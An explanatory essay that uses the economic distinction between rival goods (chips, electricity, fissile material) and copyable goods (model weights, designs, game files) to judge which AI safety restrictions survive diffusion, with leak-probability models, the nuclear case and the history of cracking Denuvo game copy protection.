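# Rival and non-rival inputs as a way to sort AI safety interventions

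## Rival and non-rival goods, and which inputs to AI are which

In economics, a good is *rival* if one party's use of it takes it away from others, and *non-rival* if any number of parties can use it at once. For example, a loaf of bread is rival and the recipe for it is non-rival. Building and running an artificial intelligence (AI) system requires both kinds of goods. Computer chips are rival, because a chip doing one company's work cannot do another's at the same time. The finished system is non-rival, because it is a set of files that whoever holds them can copy onto a thousand machines at almost no cost.

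Many proposals for making AI less dangerous depend on keeping something away from someone, such as advanced chips from a hostile government or a powerful model from criminals. Economists' distinction between goods that people can copy and goods they cannot may help us predict which of these barriers will hold as the technology spreads.

### Rivalry and excludability

The economist Paul Samuelson gave non-rivalry its modern definition in a 1954 paper on public spending. He defined a class of goods for which each person's consumption "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good", as quoted in Desmarais-Tremblay's history of the idea, *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*. If two people share a quantity X of bread, the amounts they eat, X₁ and X₂, add up to X, whereas each of them can consume the whole of a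 non-rival good, so X₁ = X and X₂ = X. Samuelson's follow-up paper of 1955, excerpted in *Social Goods* by the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, gives an outdoor circus and national defence as examples. He meant the definition as an extreme case and expected many real goods to be blends of rival and non-rival.

A good is *excludable* if its holder can in practice keep others from using it, whether or not the good is rival. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, Richard Musgrave was the first to define public goods by both properties together, in 1969, and the two-by-two grid in today's textbooks comes from Musgrave and Musgrave in 1973.

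Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treats rivalry as a result of technology alone, and excludability as a result of both technology and law. The code of a computer program is always non-rival, but its owner can exclude others with a law against copying, or with encryption and copy protection. A parking space at a shopping centre is rival, since two cars cannot use it at once, but in practice it is not excludable, because policing who parks there costs too much relative to the value of the space.

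In *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years*, Romer wrote more starkly that excludability "depends on a policy choice about rules". His 1990 wording suits AI better, because encryption can keep out a thief in another country even when no rule can reach them.

Excluding people from a non-rival good also has a drawback. Romer explains in *When Should We Use Intellectual Property Rights?* that strong property rights over rival goods lead to efficient outcomes, but that over non-rival goods strong rights create monopolies and weak ones leave too little reason to produce the good at all. In AI safety, restricting access to a model or a method shuts out harmless users along with dangerous ones, even though the harmless users would have left no less for anyone else.

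Nothing is perfectly non-rival, because even a design has to be stored on paper or on a disk. Romer still treats a design as non-rival because copying it costs very little compared with creating it. The ability to add is rival, because teaching it to a second person costs as much as teaching it to the first, and because it is tied to a body that can be in only one place at a time. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, describes the same contrast as one between objects and ideas. An hour of a doctor's time is an object in this sense. The design of a computer chip is an idea, which any number of assembly lines can use at once, although each chip they produce is an object.

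Most production needs both rival and non-rival inputs. Let A be the non-rival inputs, X the rival ones and F(A, X) the output. In Romer's example, a firm's engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, and the firm then makes 100,000 drives a year in a $10 million factory with 100 workers. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers but can reuse the design, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). If it also doubles the design work and gets a 30-megabyte drive, the total storage it produces triples, so F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X).

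A trained AI model is non-rival, like the design, while chips and electricity are rival, like the factory. Someone who copies the model avoids the whole cost of creating it but still has to find the chips to run it. A better method, once known, raises the output of every chip at the same time.

### What goes into an AI model

A current AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called *weights*. *Training* sets those values. The developer's computers work through enormous amounts of text or images (the *data*), the model makes predictions, such as the next word in a sentence, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The result is a set of files containing the weights. *Compute* is the processing power this takes. *Methods*, which much of the literature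 calls algorithms, are the designs and procedures for laying out the network and training it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI, and human talent as a fourth input that produces and combines them. After the main training run, developers usually *fine-tune* the model, training it further on a smaller set of data, which typically needs much less compute. *Inference* is running the finished model to get outputs. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but people ask for so many answers that inference uses most AI compute. Amazon's cloud business said inference made up 90% of its own workload.

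A developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download (an *open-weight* model) or keep them on its own servers and let customers send in questions (*hosted access*).

These terms are enough to fill in the economists' grid.

| | Holder can keep others out | Hard to keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Chips in a data centre | Consumer graphics cards already sold |
| **Non-rival** | Weights that a developer keeps secret | Published weights |

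The owner of a graphics card can lock it in a cupboard, so the card is excludable in the ordinary sense. But a government that wants to keep such cards from some group of people would have to find millions of them in private homes, which would cost far more than it could be worth. In AI policy, the party that wants to exclude others is often not the owner, so excludability has to be judged from that party's position. From the government's position, the cards are much like Romer's parking space.

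A good can move between the columns of the grid. Secret weights become published weights when somebody posts them, and a chip leaves its maker's control when it is sold. A good could move between the rows only if what it physically is changed, which no law or leak can cause.

### Which inputs are rival

Compute is the clearest example of a rival input. A chip can perform only so many operations a second, and those used by one person are unavailable to everyone else. Sastry and colleagues reported that companies with multibillion-dollar budgets were at the time waiting months or years for large orders. Electricity is also rival, and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, calls energy "unambiguously rival". Expert labour is rival too, because an hour an expert spends on one project can't be spent on another.

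Weights, data and methods can all be copied. By Romer's definition, a secret file of weights is already non-rival, and releasing it changes only who can get at it. Garrido-Merchán confuses rivalry with excludability in describing weights as non-rival "once released". Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list trained weights as both non-rival and "Excludable until leaked". They add that nearly all the value of weights lies in combining them with the compute, data and expertise needed to use them. As in the disk-drive argument, a copyable good can still depend on rival ones for its effect.

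Several inputs are partly rival and partly non-rival. Copying a data set takes nothing away from its owner, but Garrido-Merchán points out that the work of cleaning it, removing duplicates, documenting it and checking that its use is lawful is rival. Data also ages, and Darapaneni and colleagues cite an estimate that text for training language models loses half its value in about seven years. A stolen data set is therefore worth less each year, even though the copy does not degrade.

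Expertise is partly rival and partly non-rival. An expert's hours are rival, but others can copy any method the expert manages to write down. How much of the skill of training a large model can be written down is an empirical question, and the answer determines how much of that skill is non-rival.

Hosted access combines rival and non-rival goods. The model's weights can be copied, but customers receive only answers, and each answer uses up chip time. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) treats the supply of answers as a finite budget, which a handful of companies divide up through price tiers, rate limits and rules on acceptable use. A company can therefore cut off a customer it distrusts, much as a data centre can. But once a customer has the answers, they can be copied like any other text and used to train another model.

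### The case for governing compute

Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions, use this contrast to argue that, of all the inputs, compute gives governments the best chance of overseeing AI. They reason that compute matters because models have grown more capable as developers trained them with more of it. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Governments can also control compute, they argue, because it consists of physical, rival objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easily shared.

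They argue that rules on how people use a model are not enough, because a single copy runs on relatively little compute, copies travel easily, and those who steal one may be criminals or hostile states whom legal penalties hardly affect. Control therefore has to start with the inputs needed to make the model. They also cite the United States government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

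They rated each input, and the trained model that results, on four properties. One is detectability, or how easily outsiders can notice it. A cluster of 20,000 leading chips, for instance, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Two others are quantifiability, or how well people can measure and verify it, and supply concentration, or how few producers it comes from.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration |
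|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These judgements date from February 2024 and use three coarse grades, and some depend on market conditions that can change. Sastry and colleagues warn that large training runs would become harder to detect if developers learned to spread them over many sites, and that the concentration of the chip industry may not last. They also note that American export controls exempted consumer chips, which were growing more powerful.

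Rivalry is not one of the four properties. Even in the paper that most emphasizes the contrast between rival and non-rival inputs, knowing that an input is rival does not settle its excludability, or how well anyone can withhold it. Talent is rival, while data and trained models can be copied, yet all three are rated "medium" for excludability. Talent gets that rating partly for a moral reason, since privacy and freedom of association rightly limit what a government may do to control where researchers work and what they think about. For trained models, "medium" covers both a file under guard and a file that anyone can download, and describes neither well.

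### What it means to survive diffusion

Sastry and colleagues use the contrast to recommend one type of intervention. It could also sort safety interventions in general, if knowing whether an intervention acts on something rival or copyable helps predict whether it survives *diffusion*, the spread of a capability from its first developers to many other parties.

An intervention survives, in this sense, if it keeps lowering the risk from parties who never agreed to it. Suppose every leading developer keeps a promise to refuse help with computer viruses. This lowers the risk from the developers' own customers, but not from a group that runs a copied model on its own machines. A shortage of chips limits that group whether or not it has agreed to anything, and so does a software patch that fixes the vulnerability it meant to exploit. An intervention that only makes attacks rarer or smaller still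 survives in part.

*Restriction* keeps an input away from someone, while *provision* gives people something protective. Easy copying weakens a restriction because a single holder can supply everyone else. It strengthens provision because a software patch that one team writes can protect every machine that installs it. The simple prediction is that restrictions on rival inputs will last longer than restrictions on copyable ones, and that provision will work best where people can easily copy the protective thing.

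Sorting interventions this way can mislead. A rival input no longer limits anyone once enough of it is in private hands, as with the graphics cards, or once people can get the same result with much less of it. And a copyable input may stay secret for as long as the secrecy matters.

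## What a leak does to each kind of good

If a government controls a million advanced chips and smugglers divert 5% of them, the smugglers have 50,000 chips and the government still controls 950,000. Now suppose twenty companies hold copies of the same secret file, such as the weights of a dangerous model, and one company posts its copy online. Only 5% of the holders have leaked the file, but anyone can now get all of it, however careful the other nineteen are.

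Stealing a chip deprives its owner of it, but a thief who copies a file leaves the owner with the original. Romer's *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (1990) gives examples from that year's newspapers in which the company could still use its own secret. Two former employees of the chemical company Du Pont had demanded $10 million to keep quiet about how it made Lycra. Another firm had illicitly obtained General Electric's drawings for turbine blades, a design that General Electric valued at more than $200 million.

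A theft may add only one more holder of a file rather than make it public. A thief who wants an advantage over competitors has good reason not to publish the file, and an extortionist loses leverage once it is public. The new holder may still leak it later.

### How long a file stays secret

Let n be the number of holders, p the probability that a given holder leaks the file in any one year, and t the number of years. A holder gets through one year without a leak with probability 1 − p. If leaks are independent, all n holders get through t years without a leak with probability (1 − p)ⁿᵗ.

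If each holder has an independent 5% chance of leaking the file each year, five holders have a 0.95¹⁵ chance, or about 46%, of keeping it secret for three years. Twenty holders have a 0.95⁶⁰ chance, or about 5%. With n holders and an annual leak chance of p for each, the chance of at least one leak in any year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the first leak comes on average in year 1/(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

For comparison, suppose the same holders own equal shares of the million chips, and each has the same 5% chance per year of losing its whole share.

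| Holders | Chance the file is still secret after 3 years | Average year of the first leak | Average share of chips lost after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 20 | 14% |
| 5 | 46% | 4.4 | 14% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.6 | 14% |

The file and the chips are equally safe on average when each has a single holder. Each additional holder makes the file less safe but doesn't change the average loss of chips.

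The 5% is only an illustration, and real values are hard to find. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar formula to work out how long conspiracies can last, and estimated p for individual people from three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis. The estimates ranged from about 4 to about 245 leaks per million people per year. At the lowest rate, a group that wants to keep its risk of exposure under 5% over ten years can have at most about 1,250 members.

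At those rates, a file that 1,000 people in a company can reach would have a 0.4% to 22% chance of leaking each year. This is a loose guide, because whistleblowers who expose wrongdoing have different motives from people who steal files, and because Grimes did not include outside hackers. He also used only secrets that came out, which could make p look too high, though he used high estimates of how many people knew each secret to offset this. He concludes that secrets last mainly because few people know them, and less because each person is unusually discreet.

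Leaks may also be correlated. If all five holders store the file with the same flawed software, one hacker may reach all of them in the same week. For a given p, correlation makes three years without a leak more likely, since five leaks at once do no more harm than one. If the holders always leak together, they count as a single holder, and the chance of keeping the secret rises from 46% to 86%. But a shared flaw probably also raises p, because hackers have more reason to look for a flaw that exposes all five holders.

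Holders also differ in how likely they are to leak the file. Suppose four of the five each have a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year and the fifth has a 21% chance, so the average is still 5%. The chance of getting through three years without a leak is then 44%. Taking the file away from the careless holder raises that chance to 89%, but taking it from a careful one raises it only to 45%.

Often nobody knows what p is. If twenty holders all have the same p, and it is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the chance of three years without a leak is 28%, compared with the 5% given by the average p. If the file is still secret after those three years, p is almost certainly 1%. A long record of secrecy is some evidence that a secret will last.

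The number of holders can change too. Grimes's original formula let the probability of exposure fall as conspirators died. His *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk from every past year instead, so the total can only rise. Fewer holders slow the rise but cannot undo a leak.

### Getting it back

Police can seize a smuggled chip, and any chip they miss eventually wears out. Sastry and colleagues note that a data centre's owner can expel hackers after detecting them and regain full use of the chips. Removing a published paper from a website, by contrast, does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. Similarly, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that open-weight models "cannot be recalled" once released.

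Recovering a physical good is possible but far from certain. NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and materials, reported in 2026 that since 1996 it had removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,350 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from dozens of countries. But removing material requires knowing where it is, and thieves hide what they take. According to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) finds that stolen radioactive material stays missing more often than not. That finding covers radioactive material of every kind, most of it useless for a bomb. Still, each recovery leaves the thieves with less material, whereas deleting one copy of a published file doesn't affect the copies other people hold.

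### Four predictions about safety interventions

If this reasoning is right, it should predict how different interventions fare as AI spreads.

1. Restrictions on copyable goods fail all at once. A rule that keeps a model's weights inside five companies may work perfectly for years and then stop working in an afternoon. Stopping nineteen thieves out of twenty achieves little if the last one publishes. Copy-protection engineers know a similar problem as "break once, break everywhere".
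2. Restrictions on rival goods fail in proportion to the leak. A customs service that stops most smuggled chips leaves the smugglers with only the rest, so imperfect enforcement is still worth having.
3. Provision of copyable protections gains from spread, if people want them. A software patch can reach every machine, but each machine's owner has to install it.
4. Provision that needs scarce labour does not scale. If checking one hospital's computers takes an expert ten hours, that expert can check about 200 hospitals a year. Copying the expert's checklist does not supply the hours needed to work through it.

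One leak is enough to supply everyone who wants a dangerous file, and those people will go looking for it. A patch can also be copied to every defender, but many won't look for it, and an attacker needs only one machine whose owner hasn't installed it.

Restriction can also allow time for provision. Sastry and colleagues expect better hardware and methods to erode controls on compute, and suggest that such controls may do more to delay the spread of a capability than to prevent it. They want developers to use the powerful computers that governments can still oversee to build defences against what others will later do on computers without oversight. A restriction that is certain to fail in five years could still be worth having if the defences take four years to build.

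### Whether excludability does the work

Perhaps all that matters is whether anyone can in practice keep others from using a good, rival or not. A file is non-rival, yet it can stay secret for a very long time. If a single holder has a 1% chance of leaking it each year, it has a 60% chance of staying secret for fifty years. Chips are rival, but some are already beyond control. Sastry and colleagues do not expect any single actor to control most of the chips that run AI in smartphones and similar devices. Sorting these two cases by rivalry alone would wrongly predict that the phone chips can be controlled and that the file will leak.

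The objection is right that rivalry cannot show how likely a barrier is to fail. But the expected loss from a failure has two parts:

expected loss = (chance that exclusion fails) × (share lost when it fails)

Making a good more excludable lowers the chance of a leak, but the size of the loss depends on whether the good is rival. Better encryption makes a file less likely to leak but does not reduce the loss if it does. A phone, by contrast, does only one phone's worth of work, however freely shops sell it. Sastry and colleagues doubt that such devices will be suited to training or running the most powerful models, so losing control of phones does not mean losing control of data centres.

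Two goods with the same expected loss can also call for different policies. A government that loses 5% of its chips every year can watch the losses build up and tighten its controls. A single holder of a file with a 5% chance of leaking each year has the same expected loss but may get no warning, and tightening security after the leak can't protect that file. Most of the effort on copyable goods therefore has to go into preventing the first leak and preparing for it.

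### Nuclear material and nuclear designs

A nuclear weapon needs both a design, which can be copied, and explosive material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which is rival. Some design information and some material have leaked.

IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts the world's weapon-usable material at about 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025. In *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control* (2017), Stanev and Fetter counted 21 publicly known seizures between 1992 and 2015, totalling 19.72 kilograms. To estimate how much the police had missed, they looked at other black markets, where authorities catch perhaps 6–16% of the heroin in the United States and 4–19% of poached African ivory. They cross-checked the result with other statistical methods and roughly doubled it to allow for large shipments that nobody had ever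 caught. Their final estimate was 90 to 250 kilograms, or between one part in 20,000 and one part in 7,000 of the 2025 stock.

Stanev and Fetter call their own assumptions "highly questionable", and official accounts are too imprecise to check them. American records leave about 2,400 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for, roughly ten times the top estimate for the whole world. There is no evidence that anyone stole it, and even if thieves had taken all of it, they would have about 0.1% of the world's stock.

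A leak can do great harm even if it is a small share of the total supply. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a first weapon, so 250 kilograms could make ten. Likewise, whether 50,000 diverted chips matter depends on how many chips a dangerous use requires, and that number tends to fall as methods improve.

The smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold Libya the blueprints of a nuclear warhead that China had tested in 1966 and Pakistan had acquired in the early 1980s (Albright 2008, *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*). When Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, inspectors sealed the blueprints, which were then sent to Washington for safekeeping. Securing Libya's set had no effect on any other copies.

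In 2004 Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files from three members of the network and found designs for smaller, more advanced warheads. A senior IAEA official asked Albright how authorities could recover such designs without knowing who had them. The Swiss government later destroyed its copies while the IAEA watched. But *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* (Crail, 2008) mentions reports that the same design had turned up on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. It was still uncertain whether Iran or North Korea, two of the network's other customers, had received it.

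Despite these leaks, only nine states had nuclear weapons at the start of 2026, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026). One reason is that a design is of little use without the material. Khan's network seems to have understood this, since according to Albright the Chinese design was an incentive for customers to buy the more expensive centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Many states that could build a bomb have also chosen not to, and Sastry and colleagues give some of the credit to inspections and export controls. Still, the two leaks differed as one would expect of rival and copyable goods, since the lost material was a tiny fraction of the total but nobody could recall the lost designs.

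A shortage of chips is a weaker defence against a leaked AI model than a shortage of enriched uranium is against a leaked bomb design. Sastry and colleagues point out that nuclear history has no obvious parallel to the release of a model's weights. Someone who steals a warhead design still has to do the hard part, which is enriching the uranium. With a model, the hard part is training, and that is already done when the weights leak. Running the model takes only moderate expertise and far fewer chips than training it.

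## Copy protection for films and games

Film and game companies have spent decades trying to stop customers from copying the files they buy. If restrictions on copyable goods fail all at once, we should see it in piracy. Unlike a leaked bomb design, a pirated film is usable without scarce inputs, since most people who want it already own a television or an ordinary computer.

### The darknet paper

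Biddle, England and colleagues, four engineers at Microsoft, explained in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002) why they expected copy protection to fail. "Darknet" was their name for all the ways people share digital content, from copying discs to file-sharing programs. They made three assumptions:

1. Some users will obtain any widely distributed film, song or program in a form that they can copy.
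2. Users will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

Only one person therefore has to break the lock on such a file, called *digital rights management* (DRM), because most customers could never break it themselves but can download an unlocked copy from somebody who did. Suppose a game has a million buyers, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of breaking the lock and sharing the unlocked game. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and with ten million buyers it rises to 99.995%.

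Biddle and colleagues used "widely distributed" to mean sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. They explicitly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people hold. Their argument therefore does not show that a model's weights will leak from the five companies that hold them. It applies better to an open-weight model with built-in safeguards, because anonymous strangers have both the weights and the safeguards.

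### Break once, break everywhere

Biddle and colleagues assumed that somebody would break individual copies of any protection system, and asked how widely each break would apply. A system is weak against "break once, break everywhere" if what an attacker learns from breaking one DVD player also works on every other player of its class, and strong if the attacker has to start again with each player.

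The DVD was their example of a weak system. Film studios scrambled their discs with the Content Scrambling System, and every licensed player could unscramble them. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a program that unscrambled the discs without a licence. Its code spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law, in principle made it a crime to develop such a tool.

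According to Biddle and colleagues, people broke DVD copy protection very soon after better compression, larger disks and faster connections made it practical to share films. Until then, few people had much to gain from attacking the system. The fact that a system has not been broken may therefore be weak evidence that it is strong. DVDs sold far better than the industry had expected, so the break did not ruin the business.

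A company can limit the damage by giving different customers different decryption keys. A satellite broadcaster may have to send the same key to millions of homes, while a cable company can send separate signals to smaller groups more cheaply. Biddle and colleagues reasoned that a broadcaster's exposure to piracy is proportional to the number of customers who share a key. Separate keys don't protect a film once someone has unlocked it, however, because the unlocked copy plays for everybody.

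A seller can also hide a mark in each copy that identifies its buyer. This may deter copying but does not prevent it, and buyers who combine several copies can damage the marks. Marking every copy differently is expensive for a film with millions of buyers but would be more practical for a secret file with twenty holders.

### How fast copies travel

Biddle and colleagues argued that the design of a DRM system may matter less than how quickly copies spread. Even sophisticated DRM would be useless if a network could deliver every file instantly to everyone who wanted it. But if people shared files only within small, isolated groups, even weak DRM would work well, because a copy unlocked in one group would not reach the others.

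Until the mid-1990s, most sharing happened in small groups. Friends handed each other floppy disks and cassette tapes, so a copy could take days or weeks to arrive, and nobody could search for what strangers had. By 1998 websites offered large collections of music, and in 1999 the file-sharing service Napster let users search one another's computers. In 2002 films were still so slow to download that renting one for a few dollars was usually better. Biddle and colleagues wanted researchers to measure how fast files spread through different kinds of network, because between the two extremes the value of copy protection depends on that speed.

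On this view, a lock delays piracy, and the length of the delay depends on how long the lock takes to break and how long copies then take to spread. Faster connections have since made copies spread very quickly, so nearly all of a game's protection now has to come from the time it takes to break the lock.

### Denuvo's first decade

Denuvo, an Austrian company that now belongs to the security firm Irdeto, makes the best-known protection for big-budget PC games. Its software makes a game's code hard to alter, so that pirates cannot simply cut out the check for a valid purchase. The company acknowledged in its first year that crackers, the people who remove such protection, eventually succeed with every game. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* supplies most of this chronology:

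| Period | How long Denuvo held |
|---|---|
| 2014 | About a month |
| 2016 | About a year and a half |
| 2017 | Less than a day for many games |
| 2018 | Weeks or months |
| 2019 | Less than a week for several major games |
| 2020–2025 | Most games stayed uncracked |
| Early 2026 | Hours for several major games |

Each time crackers defeated Denuvo's software, the company changed it, and later games resisted cracking again. These changes didn't help games that pirates already had. Each game's protection therefore failed all at once, as the theory predicts, but the protection of new games failed and recovered several times.

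The long quiet period from 2020 is harder to reconcile with the Microsoft paper. Millions of people owned these games and many more would have liked them for free, yet according to Tom's Hardware, apparently only two people were working on cracks, first someone known as Empress and later someone known as voices38. Someone with middling skills could defeat the disc checks of earlier years in an afternoon, but cracking Denuvo took a rare combination of technical ability, patience and free time, and was usually unpaid.

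Denuvo also required them again for every game, because a crack served everybody who wanted that game but did not unlock the next one. In the Microsoft paper's terms, Denuvo was weak across copies of a single game and strong across different games.

PlayGround.ru's *Статистика* reports that voices38 cracked 33 games between October 2025 and August 2026, averaging nine or ten days each. At that pace, one person can crack about 40 games a year. A cracker's working day is a rival good, so Denuvo protected games, which can be copied, by making crackers use up scarce time.

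None of this protection helped when a publisher also sold an unprotected version. In 2019 Bethesda sold *Rage 2* with Denuvo through the online shop Steam and without it through its own shop. Pirates had the game immediately, and Bethesda removed Denuvo from the Steam version two days later.

### A method that others could copy

In December 2025, a group called MKDev published a documented method for bypassing Denuvo and demonstrated it on one game. Other people soon applied it to more games. TechSpot contrasted the method with voices38's work, which was still complex and slow for each new game, and reported that a group called DenuvOwO was releasing tens of bypassed games a day.

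In early 2026, pirates had *Resident Evil Requiem* within an hour of its release and *Crimson Desert* on the day it came out. They had *Pragmata* two days before its release, according to Outlook Respawn. HotHardware said the delay between a game's release and its piracy had fallen from weeks to hours.

By late April, pirates had cracked or bypassed every Denuvo game, not counting those for virtual-reality headsets, according to a Reddit thread quoted by GamingOnLinux (2026). The count came from the piracy community itself and, as Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* points out, left out games that need a connection to an online server.

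Before December, the shortage of skilled attackers had protected most games. MKDev needed rare skill to devise the method, but using it took much less. Part of an expert's work became instructions and tools that anyone could copy. The files were no easier to copy than before, and the number of experts may not have changed.

Some of the losses came from traditional cracks, not the new method. Voices38 was getting faster at making them, and had one ready for *Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* on its launch day in May 2026. But one person cracking games one at a time could not have cleared the backlog in a few months.

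The new method also required pirates to turn off some of their computer's security features. Tom's Hardware reports that the people who repackage pirated games for easy download at first refused to carry these releases, and later labelled them clearly. A game can therefore be on the list of defeated titles even though many would-be pirates avoid it.

Irdeto promised stronger versions of Denuvo that would not slow games down, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*. TechSpot noted that DenuvOwO took a few days instead of hours to bypass the protection on one later title. The publisher 2K reportedly added a compulsory online check every 14 days to *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. The check makes the customer's copy depend on a server that the company controls. This brings the game slightly closer to hosted access, although most of it still runs on the customer's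 machine.

### The lawsuit against voices38

In September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California over cracks of 26 games, including *Hogwarts Legacy* and *Black Myth: Wukong*. According to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, this was apparently the company's first case against a cracker in an American court. Denuvo does not own the copyright in the games, so it relied on the part of the DMCA that forbids breaking digital locks and lets anyone harmed by a violation sue. It asked for damages and an order covering all current and future Denuvo games.

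Denuvo sued the cracker Voices38 without knowing their real identity. It had linked a Reddit account, an account on the chat service Discord and seven Steam accounts to the cracker. Voices38 replied on Reddit that "Everything will continue as normal", according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026).

The suit may have had more effect on other people. DenuvOwO closed later that month, and Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, links the closure to Denuvo's attempt to unmask voices38. The group gave no explicit reason, according to Tagliaferri, in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*. CS.RIN, a forum in Russia where the group's releases often appeared first, deleted its links to them and banned some of the group's members. But the group had relied on common open-source tools, and Tagliaferri reports that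 others are expected to be able to repeat its work fairly easily.

On 16 October the court allowed Denuvo to demand account records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* describes the responses. Discord had no email address, telephone number or internet address for the account. Reddit raised eleven objections and handed over nothing. Valve supplied records for all seven Steam accounts, but the billing names differed and the data pointed to several countries, including Germany, Brazil and Kazakhstan. Somebody closed one of those accounts on the day the court gave permission.

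In late November Denuvo asked for more time to pursue email and internet providers, a private file-sharing site and cryptocurrency payments. The extension would run until 15 March, according to Sobiraj (2026) in *Denuvo versus voices38*. Voices38 has meanwhile released more cracks, including *Atomfall* in October and *Phantom Blade Zero* in November.

A court can stop someone from cracking games but cannot recall a method they have already published. When only two people were cracking Denuvo, catching one of them might have protected many future games. If the inventors of the 2025 method were caught, everyone else could still use it, though fear of a lawsuit may make the method harder to find.

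### Why a temporary lock can pay

Game publishers paid for Denuvo knowing that it would probably fail, because a game earns most of its money soon after release. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much delaying piracy was worth in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published in *Entertainment Computing*. He studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise online's *Games*. Publishers seldom reveal weekly sales, so Volckmann estimated them from the numbers of user reviews and players on Steam, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

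Comparing the revenue of cracked and uncracked games would mislead if crackers targeted the most popular games first. Volckmann looked for traits that predicted an early crack and found none. Price and user ratings made no difference, and TechSpot reports that popularity and genre didn't either. He therefore treated the date of a crack as random and compared the revenue of games cracked early with that of games whose protection was still intact.

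WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives his estimates by the timing of the crack:

| When crackers broke the protection | Estimated loss of revenue |
|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Close to zero |

These figures fit a simple account. Suppose that once a crack is out, piracy takes a fixed share s of all later sales. Then

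loss = s × (share of revenue still to come)

In release week nearly all the revenue is still to come, so s, the share of remaining revenue lost to a crack, is about 20%. A loss of 5% at six weeks implies that about a quarter of the revenue is left by then, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. For a game that would otherwise earn $100 million, a crack costs $20 million in the first week and $5 million in the sixth. Copy protection that is certain to fail after six weeks is therefore worth $15 million to the publisher, minus Denuvo's fee and any sales lost because the protection deters buyers.

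Press accounts differ on the average loss. Heise online reports a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks, while Slashdot reports an average of 19%. If the total covers only those twelve weeks, a crack near the end of that period could barely reduce it, regardless of later sales. The case for dropping protection after three months therefore depends on Volckmann's other finding, that games earn little after that. Ubisoft, Electronic Arts and Square Enix have removed Denuvo from games some months after release, according to TechSpot.

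The estimates depend on crack dates being random. Volckmann could test only the traits he could measure, and crackers may know which games pirates most want. If they work on those first, the losses he measured would be larger than a typical game's. Reviews and player counts are also imperfect substitutes for sales, particularly if customers who would pirate a game are more or less likely than others to review it.

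Every game in the study had Denuvo at release, so the comparison also leaves out customers who refuse to buy games that have it. Players have long complained that Denuvo slows games down, which the company denies. Tagliaferri reports a test on one powerful computer in which *Assassin's Creed Mirage* ran 15% faster on average without the protection. Biddle and colleagues warned in 2002 that a locked song is less useful than a pirated one, so stronger locks can drive customers away. They advised sellers to compete with pirates on convenience and price.

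The 2026 bypasses weaken the case for buying Denuvo, because it protects almost none of the launch revenue if it fails within hours. Publishers still use it, and the PC version of *Final Fantasy 7 Revelation* will have it. They may expect Denuvo to recover, as it did after 2017 and 2019, or expect most customers to avoid bypasses that make their computers less secure.

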